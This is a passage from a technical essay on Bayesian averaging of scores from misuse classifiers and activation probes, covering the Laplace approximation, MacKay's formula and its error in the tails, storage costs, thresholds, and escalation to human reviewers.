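Suppose a toy classifier has one input per topic, equal to 1 if the request is on that topic and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.1. Topic A has 400 training examples, 374 of them harmful. Topic B has only 4, all harmful. Both get a plug-in score of 0.93. For topic A, the curvature is 400 × 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.1, or about 25, so σ is 0.2 and the average stays at 0.93. For topic B, the curvature is about 0.35, so σ is 1.7 and the average drops to 0.86.

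With a single weight, it is also easy to integrate numerically over the true posterior, which gives 0.915 for topic B. The Laplace approximation moved the score in the right direction but almost four times as far as it should have. Four harmful examples out of four are unlikely if the weight is negative but compatible with a very large weight, so the true posterior has a long tail only toward high weights. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it puts too much probability on low weights.

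The Edinburgh note warns of this problem in high dimensions, where many directions may have only a few informative examples. The extreme case is a classifier that separates its training examples perfectly, which is usually possible when there are more weights than examples. If weight decay is also weak, nearly all training scores are close to 0 or 1, so the p(1−p) factors are close to 0 and H is close to λI. The logit variance then mostly reflects the prior.

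### Averaging the sigmoid

The rest is a one-dimensional problem, however many weights the classifier has: average sigmoid(a) over a normal distribution for the logit a, with mean μ and variance σ². Gauss–Hermite quadrature does this by evaluating the sigmoid at a few well-chosen points. The three-point version uses the mean and the two points √3 standard deviations either side:

average ≈ ⅔ sigmoid(μ) + ⅙ sigmoid(μ + √3σ) + ⅙ sigmoid(μ − √3σ)

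A wide distribution needs more points, but even 20 cost almost nothing compared with running a language model.

MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed a shortcut that needs only one evaluation:

average ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8))

He called the effect "moderation" of the classifier's outputs. Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen had used the same approximation in 1990.

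The formula works because the sigmoid looks much like Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (the probit curve). Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) give the derivation in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*. At zero, the sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 and Φ has a slope of 1/√(2π). Stretching Φ to match the sigmoid's slope gives Φ(ca), with c = √(π/8) ≈ 0.63, which never differs from the sigmoid by more than about 0.018.

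Unlike the sigmoid, Φ has a closed-form average over a normal distribution. Φ(ca) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below ca, so its average over a normal a is the probability that Z − ca is negative. Z and a are independent, so Z − ca is normal with mean −cμ and variance 1 + c²σ², and this probability is Φ(cμ/√(1 + c²σ²)). Switching back from Φ to the sigmoid, with c² = π/8, gives MacKay's formula.

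### The error for rare harms

A gap of 0.018 matters little for a score near 0.5, but it is 18 times as large as a score of 0.001. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook that explains the same identity, plots the approximation's absolute error, which makes the error in the tails look small. But at a logit of −7 the sigmoid is 0.0009, while the stretched probit curve is about 160 times smaller.

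The table compares MacKay's formula with accurate numerical integration for σ = 1.

| Mean logit | Plug-in score | Exact average | MacKay's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.303 | 0.300 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| −3 | 0.0474 | 0.0693 | 0.0730 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0108 | 0.0142 |
| −7 | 0.00091 | 0.00150 | 0.00265 |

At −2, the formula is almost exact. At −7, averaging should raise the score by 0.0006, but the formula raises it by 0.0017, so its error is about twice the correct increase. An operator who regards a miss as 500 times as bad as a false alarm has a probability threshold of about 0.002. That operator would allow this request using either the plug-in score or the exact average, but would refuse it using MacKay's formula.

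MacKay's formula overestimates the average for very negative logits because it shrinks the logit by a fixed proportion. For these logits, sigmoid(a) is nearly eᵃ, and the average of eᵃ over a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² is exactly e^(μ+σ²/2). Averaging therefore multiplies a tiny score by e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 for σ = 1, whether the mean logit is −7 or −10. The multiplier from MacKay's formula instead grows from 2.9 at −7 to 4.6 at −10.

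Skipping the last step of the derivation and keeping the probit curve would be worse. At −7, the probit curve gives 0.0001, below even the plug-in score. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise report that converting back to the sigmoid improves the approximation, perhaps because the sigmoid's thicker tails suit the original problem better.

Published tests rarely reveal this error because they mostly use moderate probabilities. Sadatsafavi and Riley found that the formula matched numerical integration on heart-attack data, but the average risk in that data was 7%, a logit of about −2.6. Mucsányi and colleagues compared approximations on synthetic mean logits between −1 and 1.

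### Alternatives to MacKay's formula

Quadrature is the simplest remedy for a classifier that works in the tail. At a mean logit of −7, three-point quadrature gives 0.00149, within 1% of the exact value. The exponential formula e^(μ+σ²/2) gives 0.00150, but it is accurate only when nearly all the relevant logits are far below zero.

Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, tested a fixed formula for the average and found a relative error below 2% over the range of means and variances he considered. First- and second-order Taylor expansions had much larger errors over that range. The second-order expansion is p + ½σ²p(1−p)(1−2p), where p is the plug-in score. In the rare-harm example it gives 0.0014, which is more accurate than MacKay's formula, but it becomes inaccurate as σ grows.

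*Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (2026) gives a more recent closed form. It replaces the sigmoid with sums of exponential terms, using fitted coefficients near zero and the sigmoid's own series further out. Each term has an exact average over a normal distribution. The paper describes the result as very accurate. In the lower tail, the leading term is the exponential formula times a factor close to 1, so the approximation should suit small probabilities.

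Mucsányi and colleagues mainly wanted a closed form for classifiers with many classes. Their method averages each class separately and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a classifier with one sigmoid output, their average is MacKay's formula, so it has the same error in the tails. They also offer a version that replaces the sigmoid with Φ during training. Its average, Φ(μ/√(1+σ²)), is exact for a single output. To use it, a developer would have to retrain the last layer, and the outputs before Φ would no longer be log-odds.

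Their results also show that a closer approximation to the average is not always better calibrated. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the closed form for the sigmoid version had a calibration error of 0.010, against 0.015 for averages over 1,000 random draws. Averages over 100 draws also had an error of 0.015, so sampling noise does not explain the gap. The closed form's approximation error happened to improve calibration. For the version with Φ, the two methods were about equally calibrated.

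### Storing the covariance of a large classifier

The matrix H has a row and a column for every weight, so storing it becomes a problem for large probes. Cunningham and colleagues use a model with 46 layers of width 4,096 to illustrate the resources that probing requires. A probe on all the layers has 188,416 weights. Its full covariance matrix has 35.5 billion entries and takes up about 142 GB at four bytes per entry, or half that if the software exploits the matrix's symmetry.

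A company could feasibly compute such a matrix once, but using it on live traffic is harder. Finding σ² for a single token takes about 71 billion operations, roughly nine times as many as the small language model uses, and the probe is meant to need less computation than that model.

The diagonal approximation, the alternative that needs the fewest computing resources, keeps only the diagonal of H and so treats the weights as independent. This reduces storage to below 1 MB. But neighbouring layers of a language model carry much of the same information, which makes the approximation inaccurate for the requests that matter most. Suppose a probe has two inputs that were equal in every training example, so that H has 101 on the diagonal and 100 elsewhere (λ = 1). The data determine the sum of the two weights well but barely constrain their difference. The correct σ² is 0.01 for a familiar request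 with inputs (1, 1) and 2 for a request with inputs (1, −1), a combination that never occurred in training. The diagonal approximation gives 0.02 for both.

The Kronecker-factored approximation describes each layer's covariance with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. As *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the number of entries in each matrix is the square of the number of inputs or outputs. For a layer with thousands of both, the two matrices together are much smaller than the full covariance. A probe has a single output, so its input matrix is as big as the full covariance and the approximation saves no memory.

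The Laplace approximation suits fine-tuned classifiers better, especially those trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a language model and trains small added matrices. Laplace-LoRA applies the approximation to these matrices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) models uncertainty only in an r × r matrix per layer. With r = 16, the diagonal version stores r² = 256 numbers per layer, and the full Kronecker version stores about r⁴, or roughly 65,000. Both are easily manageable.

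For an all-layer probe, a developer could instead keep a separate block of H for each of the 46 layers, ignoring correlations between layers. The blocks take about 3 GB and 1.5 billion operations per token. A low-rank approximation keeps only the directions in which the data are most informative and gives every other direction its prior variance of 1/λ. With 1,000 directions, it needs under 1 GB and a few hundred million operations. It overestimates the variance because it discards the weaker information in the remaining directions.

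A last-layer approximation holds everything before the final weighted sum fixed. If that sum runs over 128 numbers, the size of the Iris Cyber Probe's running memory, the covariance matrix has 129 rows and fits in 67 KB. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) compared these options on image classifiers. Diagonal versions performed significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones. Applying the approximation only to the last layer of an already trained network usually worked better than applying it to all layers, which tended to make the network underfit. The last-layer version also added almost nothing to the running time.

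Their results on unfamiliar images matter for choosing a threshold, because averaging lowered confidence considerably but barely changed how well it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average confidence on images from other datasets was 76% with the plug-in score, 69% with the default last-layer version and 56% with the version they found most robust. The area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one) was 92.1%, 92.2% and 92.4% respectively. An ensemble of separately trained networks reached 94.0%.

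### Overconfidence far from the training data

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the best-known theoretical case for a last-layer posterior. A ReLU network combines weighted sums with a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so far enough from the origin it is linear along any straight line. Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that, as a result, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, even if the input is meaningless.

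Averaging limits how confident the classifier can become as the input grows. When the input is multiplied by a factor δ, the logit eventually grows in proportion to δ, but so does its standard deviation. In MacKay's formula the two cancel, and the moderated logit approaches a constant, about 1.6 times the ratio of the logit to its standard deviation. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to guarantee such a limit. The decision boundary at 0.5 doesn't move, because the formula shrinks the logit without changing its sign.

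The formula's ceiling can be high, for example 99.2% when the logit is three times its standard deviation. A larger prior variance 1/λ lowers the ceiling because it makes σ larger. As the prior variance approaches zero, the averaged score approaches the plug-in score.

In the experiments, the team trained networks to distinguish two similar classes of images and then showed them random noise multiplied by 100. For the CIFAR-10 pair, average confidence on noise was 98.9% with the plug-in score and 50.6% after averaging over the last-layer posterior. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, lowered confidence on noise only to 97.6%. Averaging also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The researchers had chosen the prior variance partly by rewarding low confidence on random noise, so the low confidence in the noise test was partly a result of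 that tuning.

The theorem applies only loosely to misuse classifiers, because text can't be multiplied by a large constant and most language models rescale their activations before each layer's computation. An unfamiliar request is more likely to produce activations with an unusual direction than with an unusually large size. A last-layer posterior can detect this difference only if it is still present in the last layer's features, φ(x). If the network maps an obscure synthesis route to nearly the same features as a familiar homework question, σ is small however strange the request is.

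How much uncertainty a last-layer posterior leaves out depends on the kind of classifier. A linear probe uses the activations of a model that was not trained on the harm labels, so the posterior covers every parameter fitted to those labels. It still omits uncertainty about whether the chosen activations contain the necessary information. When a classifier is fine-tuned from a language model, the labels also shape the features, but a last-layer posterior treats those features as known. It also describes only one solution, although training the network from another starting point may produce different features. Logistic regression on fixed features does not have this second problem, because its posterior has a single peak.

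### How large the logit variance is likely to be

Averaging matters only if σ is large enough to change a score. The formulas above imply that the average of σ² over the training data, with borderline examples counting most, is at most the number of weights divided by the sum of p(1−p) over all examples.

As an example, the Iris Cyber Probe's training set has about a million chunks. Suppose that the loss is an ordinary likelihood and that p(1−p) averages 0.05, as it would if typical scores were around 0.05 or 0.95. If the chunks are independent, the sum is about 52,000. But there are about 20 chunks per conversation, and chunks about the same project repeat much of the same information. If each conversation counted as only one independent example, the sum would be about 2,600. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on a typical σ for three sizes of last layer.

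| Weights | Independent chunks | One independent example per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 5,121 (a probe on one layer of width 5,120) | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 188,416 (the 46-layer probe) | 1.9 | 8.5 |

For the small last layer, averaging makes almost no difference on familiar requests. Even at σ = 0.22, it raises a tiny probability by only 2.5%. For the single-layer probe, the increase ranges from 5% to a factor of 2.7, depending on how redundant the chunks are. The standard Laplace calculation treats every example as independent, so it gives the 5% figure unless the developer corrects for the redundancy. The bounds for the largest probe are loose because weight decay limits how far most of its weights can vary.

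Indirect evidence suggests that the uncertainty on familiar attacks is small even for large probes. Cunningham and colleagues trained an all-layer probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples did not improve it. The probe's labels were scores from a larger classifier, so a posterior fitted to them describes uncertainty about how the probe should imitate that classifier, but not the possibility that the classifier is wrong.

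A new category of harm is different, because only the number of examples that bear on it counts. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, compares three datasets in which 2% of cases have the outcome. With 20 such cases out of 1,000, there is a problem. With 200 out of 10,000, the analysis may be fine, and with 2,000 out of 100,000 it certainly is. The curvature matrix depends on nearly the same count, because when p is small, p(1−p) is almost equal to p, so its sum is roughly the expected number of harmful examples.

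Suppose a developer adds 300 harmful chunks about a new type of attack, which the classifier recognises by 20 features that hardly occur elsewhere. With the same average of 0.05, these chunks contribute a sum of 15, so σ can be as high as 1.15. Averaging would then almost double a very small harm score. If the chunks came from only 15 conversations, the data would barely constrain the 20 weights, and the prior would largely determine σ.

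In a direction that no training example covers, σ² is inversely proportional to λ, so dividing λ by ten makes σ about three times larger. Daxberger and colleagues recommend choosing λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. That criterion depends only on requests like those in the training set. A more direct test would be to leave one harm category out of training, compute σ for its requests, then restore the category and measure how far their logits move.

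## Which requests change sides of the threshold

Averaging changes nearly every harm score, but it changes a decision only when a score crosses the threshold. With a probability threshold, MacKay's formula predicts which scores will cross. Rate thresholds need separate treatment because they move with the scores.

### The condition for a changed decision

Let t be the probability threshold and μ a request's logit under the best-fitting parameters. An operator using the plug-in score flags the request if sigmoid(μ) is at least t. Because the sigmoid rises everywhere, this is equivalent to

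μ ≥ logit(t)

MacKay's formula divides μ by √(1 + πσ²/8) before applying the sigmoid. An operator using the averaged score therefore flags the request if

μ ≥ logit(t) × √(1 + πσ²/8)

The decision changes for requests whose μ lies between these two cut-offs. The square root is 1 when σ is 0 and grows with σ, so averaging moves the cut-off away from zero, and further for more uncertain requests. At a threshold of 0.5, logit(t) is 0, so both cut-offs are 0 and no decision changes. Below 0.5, averaging makes the cut-off more negative, so the operator flags everything the plug-in score would have flagged and some other requests too. Above 0.5, averaging raises the cut-off, so the operator flags fewer requests and no new ones.

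At a threshold of 0.1, logit(t) is −2.20. If σ is 2, the square root is 1.60 and the cut-off falls to −3.52, which corresponds to a plug-in score of 2.9%. Averaging therefore adds flags for requests with plug-in scores between 2.9% and 10%. If σ is 0.5, it adds them only between 9.1% and 10%. At a threshold of 0.9 with σ = 2, averaging instead removes flags from requests with plug-in scores between 90% and 97.1%.

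The table shows the lowest plug-in score at which a request is flagged after averaging. The figures in brackets come from accurate numerical integration instead of MacKay's formula.

| Threshold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80% (0.89%) | 0.44% (0.62%) | 0.06% (0.17%) |
| 10% | 9.1% (9.2%) | 7.0% (7.2%) | 2.9% (3.2%) |
| 50% | 50% (50%) | 50% (50%) | 50% (50%) |
| 90% | 90.9% (90.8%) | 93.0% (92.8%) | 97.1% (96.8%) |

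At the 1% threshold, the two sets of figures diverge because of the formula's error in the tail.

The bounds on σ derived earlier from the size of the Iris Cyber Probe's training set suggest how far the cut-off might move in practice. For a last layer of 129 weights, even the more cautious bound of 0.22 moves a 10% cut-off only to 9.8%. For a single-layer probe with 5,121 weights, the bound of 0.31 moves it to 9.6%, and the bound of 1.4 moves it to about 5%.

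A narrow band of scores can contain many requests, because low scores are much more common than high ones. Suppose the plug-in logits are normally distributed with mean −6 and standard deviation 1.5, so the median score is 0.25%. With a threshold of 10%, the operator flags 0.56% of requests using the plug-in score. Using the exact average, the operator flags 0.68% if every request has σ = 0.5, and 4.3% if all have σ = 2.

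The condition also explains why Sam, the example heart-attack patient, was a close call. Under the Jeffreys prior, Sadatsafavi and Riley give a 95% interval for Sam's risk of 1.3% to 9.1%, which implies a σ of about 0.52. If the treatment threshold is 4%, a doctor using MacKay's formula would then treat patients whose plug-in risk is at least 3.4%, while a doctor using the exact average would treat those at about 3.6% or above. Sam's plug-in risk is 3.6%, so Sam clearly qualifies for treatment under MacKay's formula but is borderline under the exact average.

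### Why 0.5 is the neutral point

The exact average has the same neutral point as MacKay's formula if the posterior of the logit is symmetric around μ. To see this, pair each plausible logit that lies a distance d above μ with the equally plausible one that lies d below it. The two probabilities average

½ + ½ × sinh(μ) / (cosh(μ) + cosh(d))

Here sinh(μ) is (e^μ − e^(−μ))/2, which has the same sign as μ, and cosh(d) is (e^d + e^(−d))/2, which equals 1 at d = 0 and grows with d. At d = 0, the expression equals the plug-in score. A larger d makes the fraction smaller without changing its sign, so the average of each pair lies between the plug-in score and 0.5, and so does the posterior mean, which averages these pairs.

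Without symmetry, averaging can change a decision even at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the best fit gives a logit of 0.1, and two other equally plausible sets of parameters give −3 and 0.5. The plug-in score is 0.52, but the three probabilities average 0.40. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo dropout, which averages a network's outputs over many runs with randomly chosen units switched off, can also move the decision boundary. An ensemble of separately trained probes can do the same, because its average may not fall on the same side of 0.5 as a given member's score.

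The guarantee also fails for classifiers with three or more classes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a multiclass version of MacKay's formula that divides each class's logit by its own factor. Suppose a classifier assigns "harmful" a logit of 2 with σ = 2.5, "suspicious" a logit of 1.5 with σ = 0.3, and "benign" a logit of 0. Division reduces the "harmful" logit to 1.08 and the "suspicious" logit to 1.47, so the most probable class changes from "harmful" to "suspicious". An operator who replaces a harm score with a set of categories therefore can't assume that averaging will keep the same top category.

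### How much expected harm averaging adds

Since averaging raises every score below 0.5, it also raises the total number of harmful requests that the classifier predicts when harm is rare. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, studied this effect in simulations. They fitted regressions with the Jeffreys prior and then averaged over the posterior using the approximation

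average ≈ p + (0.5 − p) × h

where p is the plug-in score and h is the leverage of a training example, a measure of how strongly its own label influences its prediction. The leverage equals p(1−p)σ², so this is the second-order Taylor expansion in another form.

In these regressions, the leverages (h) of all the training examples add up to the number of parameters. If harm is rare, p is close to 0 for most examples, so averaging raises their scores by about h/2. Over the whole training set, averaging raises the expected number of harmful examples by about half the number of parameters, however large the set is.

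The worst case in the simulations had 500 people, about 25 expected events and 11 parameters. The Jeffreys prior alone overestimated the event rate by 19.4%, or about five events, and averaging doubled the overestimate to 38.8%. The averaged predictions also had the largest errors in almost all settings. Averaging helped under the same prior in the heart-attack data, but there Sadatsafavi and Riley measured the benefit of the resulting decisions at particular thresholds, while Puhr and colleagues' simulations measured how far each prediction was from the true probability.

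For a classifier with 129 weights in its last layer, the rule implies at most about 65 extra expected harmful examples. This excess is trivial if the training set has 10,000 harmful examples, but a 13% overestimate if it has only 500. Weight decay reduces this excess because it lowers the leverages.

An operator who notices the overestimate may correct it by subtracting a constant from every averaged logit. Averaging with this correction can remove flags as well as add them at thresholds below 0.5. For example, a familiar request with a plug-in score of 10.2% and almost no logit variance stays above a 10% threshold after averaging alone. Subtracting 0.12 from its logit, enough to undo a 13% overestimate, lowers its score to about 9%. The operator would then release this request while still flagging some uncertain ones that passed before averaging.

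### A temperature for each request

Under a rate threshold that the operator re-tunes after every change to the scores, only the ranking matters. Here it helps to compare MacKay's formula with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, the temperature. MacKay's formula also divides by a temperature, but one that depends on the request x:

T(x) = √(1 + πσ²(x)/8)

If σ is the same for all requests, so is T, and the formula becomes ordinary temperature scaling. Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change their order. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores when there are two classes. A re-tuned rate threshold therefore flags exactly the same requests as before. This also holds for the exact average, because it always rises with μ when σ is fixed.

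An operator who switches to averaged scores needs to re-tune the cut-off. If the operator keeps an old cut-off of 0.9, the number of flags will drop even when σ is constant. That drop could look like an improvement in the false-alarm rate, but raising the cut-off on the plug-in scores could have achieved it too.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the same point about a wider family of corrections. They study classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is too low. If such a classifier must answer a fixed share of questions, any correction that preserves the order of its confidence scores leaves the set of answered questions unchanged. To improve that set, a developer needs information about the individual input that the original score lacks, for example from an ensemble. Logit variance is also information of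 this kind. Temperature scaling can slightly reorder confidence scores when there are more than two classes, but not for a harm score, which has only two.

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) describes a module trained to predict a temperature for each input. The module assigns high temperatures to regions where the classifier is often wrong, such as between cats and dogs. MacKay's temperature instead depends on how well the training data determine the logit. If a classifier is trained on thousands of ambiguous requests of one kind, it may still often misclassify them, but σ will be small because borderline examples add so much curvature. MacKay's temperature is also never below 1, so it can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

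### Two requests that swap places

In an invented example, an English question about cracking passwords has a logit of −2.0 with σ = 0.3, and a Wolof question about a veterinary poison has a logit of −2.6 with σ = 2.5.

| | English question | Wolof question |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in logit μ | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Plug-in score | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Temperature T | 1.02 | 1.86 |
| Logit after division | −1.97 | −1.40 |
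| Averaged score | 12.3% | 19.8% |

If the operator can flag only one more request, it flags the English question under the plug-in score and the Wolof question after averaging. Numerical integration gives almost the same averages, 12.3% and 19.7%, so the swap is not an artefact of the formula.

In general, a request with the higher plug-in logit μ₁ ranks below one with the lower logit μ₂ if μ₁/T₁ < μ₂/T₂. A small difference in σ therefore reverses the order only if the two logits are already close. In this example, the Wolof question ranks above the English one only if its σ exceeds about 1.4. Most pairs of requests in real traffic would keep their order if σ stayed below 0.3, as the bounds for small last layers suggest it does for familiar requests.

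There is little evidence about whether such swaps improve the ranking of rare events. Puhr and colleagues analysed 440 heart surgery patients, 16 of whom had complications where surgeons had accessed the blood vessels. They measured how often each method ranked a patient with a complication above one without. Adding the averaging correction gave 68.2%, the best of any method they tried, and subtracting it gave 61.4%, the worst. With only 16 complications, chance could explain much of this gap. In their simulations, averaging and ridge regression (a form of weight decay) produced the best rankings, but the methods differed little.

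### When harm is very rare

If nearly all requests are harmless, a well-calibrated classifier gives most of them logits far below zero. In that range, the exact average is approximately the plug-in score times e^(σ²/2). The condition for a flag becomes

μ + σ²/2 ≥ logit(t)

and a rate threshold ranks requests by μ + σ²/2.

MacKay's formula overestimates the average for very low logits, so it can rank two requests in the wrong order. For example, if one request has μ = −7 and σ = 1, and another has μ = −6.2 and negligible variance, their exact averages are 0.15% and 0.20%, so the first should rank lower. MacKay's formula gives the first an average of 0.27%, which ranks it higher.

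A rate threshold can lie above 0.5 even when harm is rare. An overconfident classifier may give so many benign requests high scores that a strict quota puts the cut-off at 0.98. Averaging then lowers the rank of uncertain requests near the cut-off instead of raising it. A request with μ = 5 and σ = 2 drops from 99.3% to about 96%, while one with μ = 4 and σ = 0.3 stays at about 98%. The more uncertain request now ranks below the other and may lose its flag.

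Balanced training data can also put a request on the wrong side of 0.5. For example, the Iris Cyber Probe's training weights harmful and benign chunks equally, which raises every logit by roughly a constant. This shift doesn't change which requests a rate threshold flags using plug-in scores, but it matters for averaged scores because it can change whether averaging raises or lowers them.

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, so that the constant is ln(999), or 6.9. A request with a logit of 2 on the balanced scale then has a corrected plug-in score of 0.73%. If its σ is 2, the averaged score depends on the order of the two steps:

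| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct for the rarity of harm, without averaging | 0.73% |
| Average first, then correct | 0.34% |
| Correct first, then average | 3.5% |

Correcting before averaging is right, because the operator wants the average probability of harm in real traffic, and each set of parameters gives that probability only after correction. The order can also change how requests rank. A familiar request with a balanced logit of 1.5 has a corrected score of 0.45%, so it ranks above the uncertain request if the developer averages first and below it if the developer corrects first.

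This example assumes that the balanced scores are otherwise sound probabilities. For probes trained with weighted losses, such as Iris and Anthropic's probe, there may be no constant that converts the scores into probabilities. In that case, it is unclear which scores averaging should raise.

### Unfamiliar languages, specialist topics and new formats

Published accounts of deployed classifiers don't report σ by type of request, so one can only infer which requests would be affected. The Laplace approximation gives a high logit variance to requests that depend on features with few informative training examples. These probably include requests in languages with little labelled data, questions from specialists such as toxicologists or radiopharmacists, and new formats such as logs from an unfamiliar software tool.

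However, these requests may not all have a high σ. If a language model represents a Wolof question much like its English translation, the two will have similar logit variances, and averaging will affect both about equally.

Bayesian averaging can shift flags toward unfamiliar requests. Suppose 10% of 100,000 requests are unfamiliar, with a posterior standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale, while the rest have a posterior standard deviation of 0.3. In both groups, the plug-in logits have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the operator flags the 100 highest plug-in scores, the cut-off is about 20%, and 10 of the flagged requests are unfamiliar. If the operator instead flags the 100 highest averaged scores, an unfamiliar request needs a plug-in score of only about 13%, while a familiar one needs about 23%. Unfamiliar requests then account for 34 of the 100 flags. Their flag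 rate rises from 0.10% to 0.34%, while the rate for familiar requests falls from 0.10% to 0.07%.

If the posterior is right, this is a better use of the 100 flags, because unfamiliar requests are more often harmful than their plug-in scores suggest. Most people newly flagged near the cut-off would still be benign, since the averaged probability of harm there is only 23%. They would include people who write in a language or work in a field that the developer's training data cover poorly. If the cut-off were above 0.5, averaging would flag these people less often, along with anyone making a harmful request of the same unfamiliar kind.

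An operator can test whether the higher rate is justified. Rabanser and Papernot describe a related check, in which a second model predicts the classifier's mistakes. If it does no better than the classifier's own confidence, there is little to gain from reordering the inputs. For a misuse classifier, the operator could take labelled requests held out of training and predict harm from μ alone, then from μ and σ together. Among requests with the same low plug-in score, those with high σ should be harmful more often. If they aren't, averaging moves flags to unfamiliar users without catching more harm. The test needs enough harmful examples from each unfamiliar group, and a developer who had those could also add them to the training data, which would reduce σ directly.

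## Escalation to a second classifier or a human reviewer

The argument for acting on the posterior mean assumes a choice between two actions. When the operator can also escalate a request, the mean may no longer be enough, depending on what information the second stage can add.

### A reviewer who finds the truth

Suppose a miss costs 19 and a false refusal costs 1, so that the probability threshold is 5%. A reviewer always finds out whether a request is harmful, and each review costs 0.2. If the probability of harm is p, the three actions have these expected losses:

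| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Pass | 19p |
| Refuse | 1 − p |
| Escalate | 0.2 |

The expected losses from allowing and refusing a request are linear in p, and the loss from escalating it is constant, so averaging any of them over the posterior gives its value at the posterior mean. The best action is therefore the same for two requests with the same mean, however much their spreads differ. Escalation is best when the mean is between 1.1% and 80%. The general limits are c/L_miss and 1 − c/L_FA, where c is the loss from a review. Here, escalation would never be best if c were more than 0.95, the expected loss from either immediate decision at the 5% threshold.

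Averaging still affects which requests are reviewed, because it changes the score. With σ = 2, a plug-in score of 0.5% becomes a posterior mean of about 2.6%, so the request goes to review instead of passing. A symmetric posterior moves every score towards 0.5, which lies inside the review interval. Averaging can therefore move requests into the interval from either side, but not out of it.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Pauker and Kassirer extended their treatment threshold to imperfect tests, and *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* dates the resulting three-option model to 1980. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas. If a reviewer recognises a share Se of harmful requests and clears a share Sp of benign ones, escalating has an expected loss of

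c + 19(1 − Se)p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

This is also linear in p, so the posterior mean still suffices. With Se = 90%, Sp = 95% and a cost of 0.2, the interval shrinks to 1.5–26%. Above 26%, the reviewer's misses make outright refusal safer. Because the upper cut-off is below 50%, averaging can also move a request from review to refusal.

The interval in which testing is worthwhile can be wide when the test is accurate. For outpatients with HIV and possible tuberculosis who are in unstable condition, de Rooij and colleagues report a treatment threshold of 29%, which researchers inferred from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. With a molecular test available, testing was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 0.92% and 77%. These figures leave out the cost of the test.

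A reviewer's accuracy may also vary with the request. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, predicts that people will do better than machines on satire and implied meanings. An operator could then use a different interval for each kind of request, but would still need only the mean within each kind.

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the probe cannot refuse by itself, so the upper cut-off for escalation is effectively 100%. This is nearly optimal if the second stage is accurate and each review adds little loss. With a perfect reviewer and a loss of 0.01 per review, the optimal escalation interval would run from 0.05% to 99%.

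### Two requests with the same score

The spread of the posterior matters when the second stage reveals the probability that a request is harmful rather than whether it is harmful. For example, a larger classifier trained on many more examples might show that 19% of requests of a certain kind are harmful without identifying which ones.

Consider two requests under the same costs. Request X has a known risk of 4%. Request Y has a risk of 0.2% with probability 0.8 and 19.2% with probability 0.2, so its mean risk is also 4%.

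| | Request X | Request Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the best immediate decision (pass) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Expected loss once the risk is known | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Value of learning the risk | 0 | 0.57 |
| Value of a perfect reviewer | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The second stage would add no information about X's risk. The operator would still pass Y if its risk turned out to be 0.2%, but would refuse it if the risk turned out to be 19.2%, reducing the expected loss from 3.65 to 0.81. This reduction of 2.84 has probability 0.2, so the average reduction is 0.57. If using the second stage adds a loss of 0.3, the operator should escalate Y but not X, although both have the same posterior mean.

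If m is the posterior mean, the value of learning the risk is

min(19m, 1 − m) − average of min(19p, 1 − p)

The function min(19p, 1 − p) is made of two straight lines that meet at the 5% threshold. The value is therefore positive only if the plausible risks lie on both sides of the threshold. If a request's risk is either 30% or 90%, its posterior is very wide, but the operator would refuse it either way, so it gains nothing from learning which is right.

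The next table applies this formula to normally distributed logits, with the posterior mean held at 4%.

| σ | Plug-in score | Value of learning the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.44 |

If the second stage adds a loss of 0.1, it would be worth using for the last two requests but not the first. For familiar requests scored by a small last layer, σ is at most 0.22 under the earlier bounds, so the spread alone would rarely justify escalation. It could for a new category of harm with few training examples.

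### What more information would be worth

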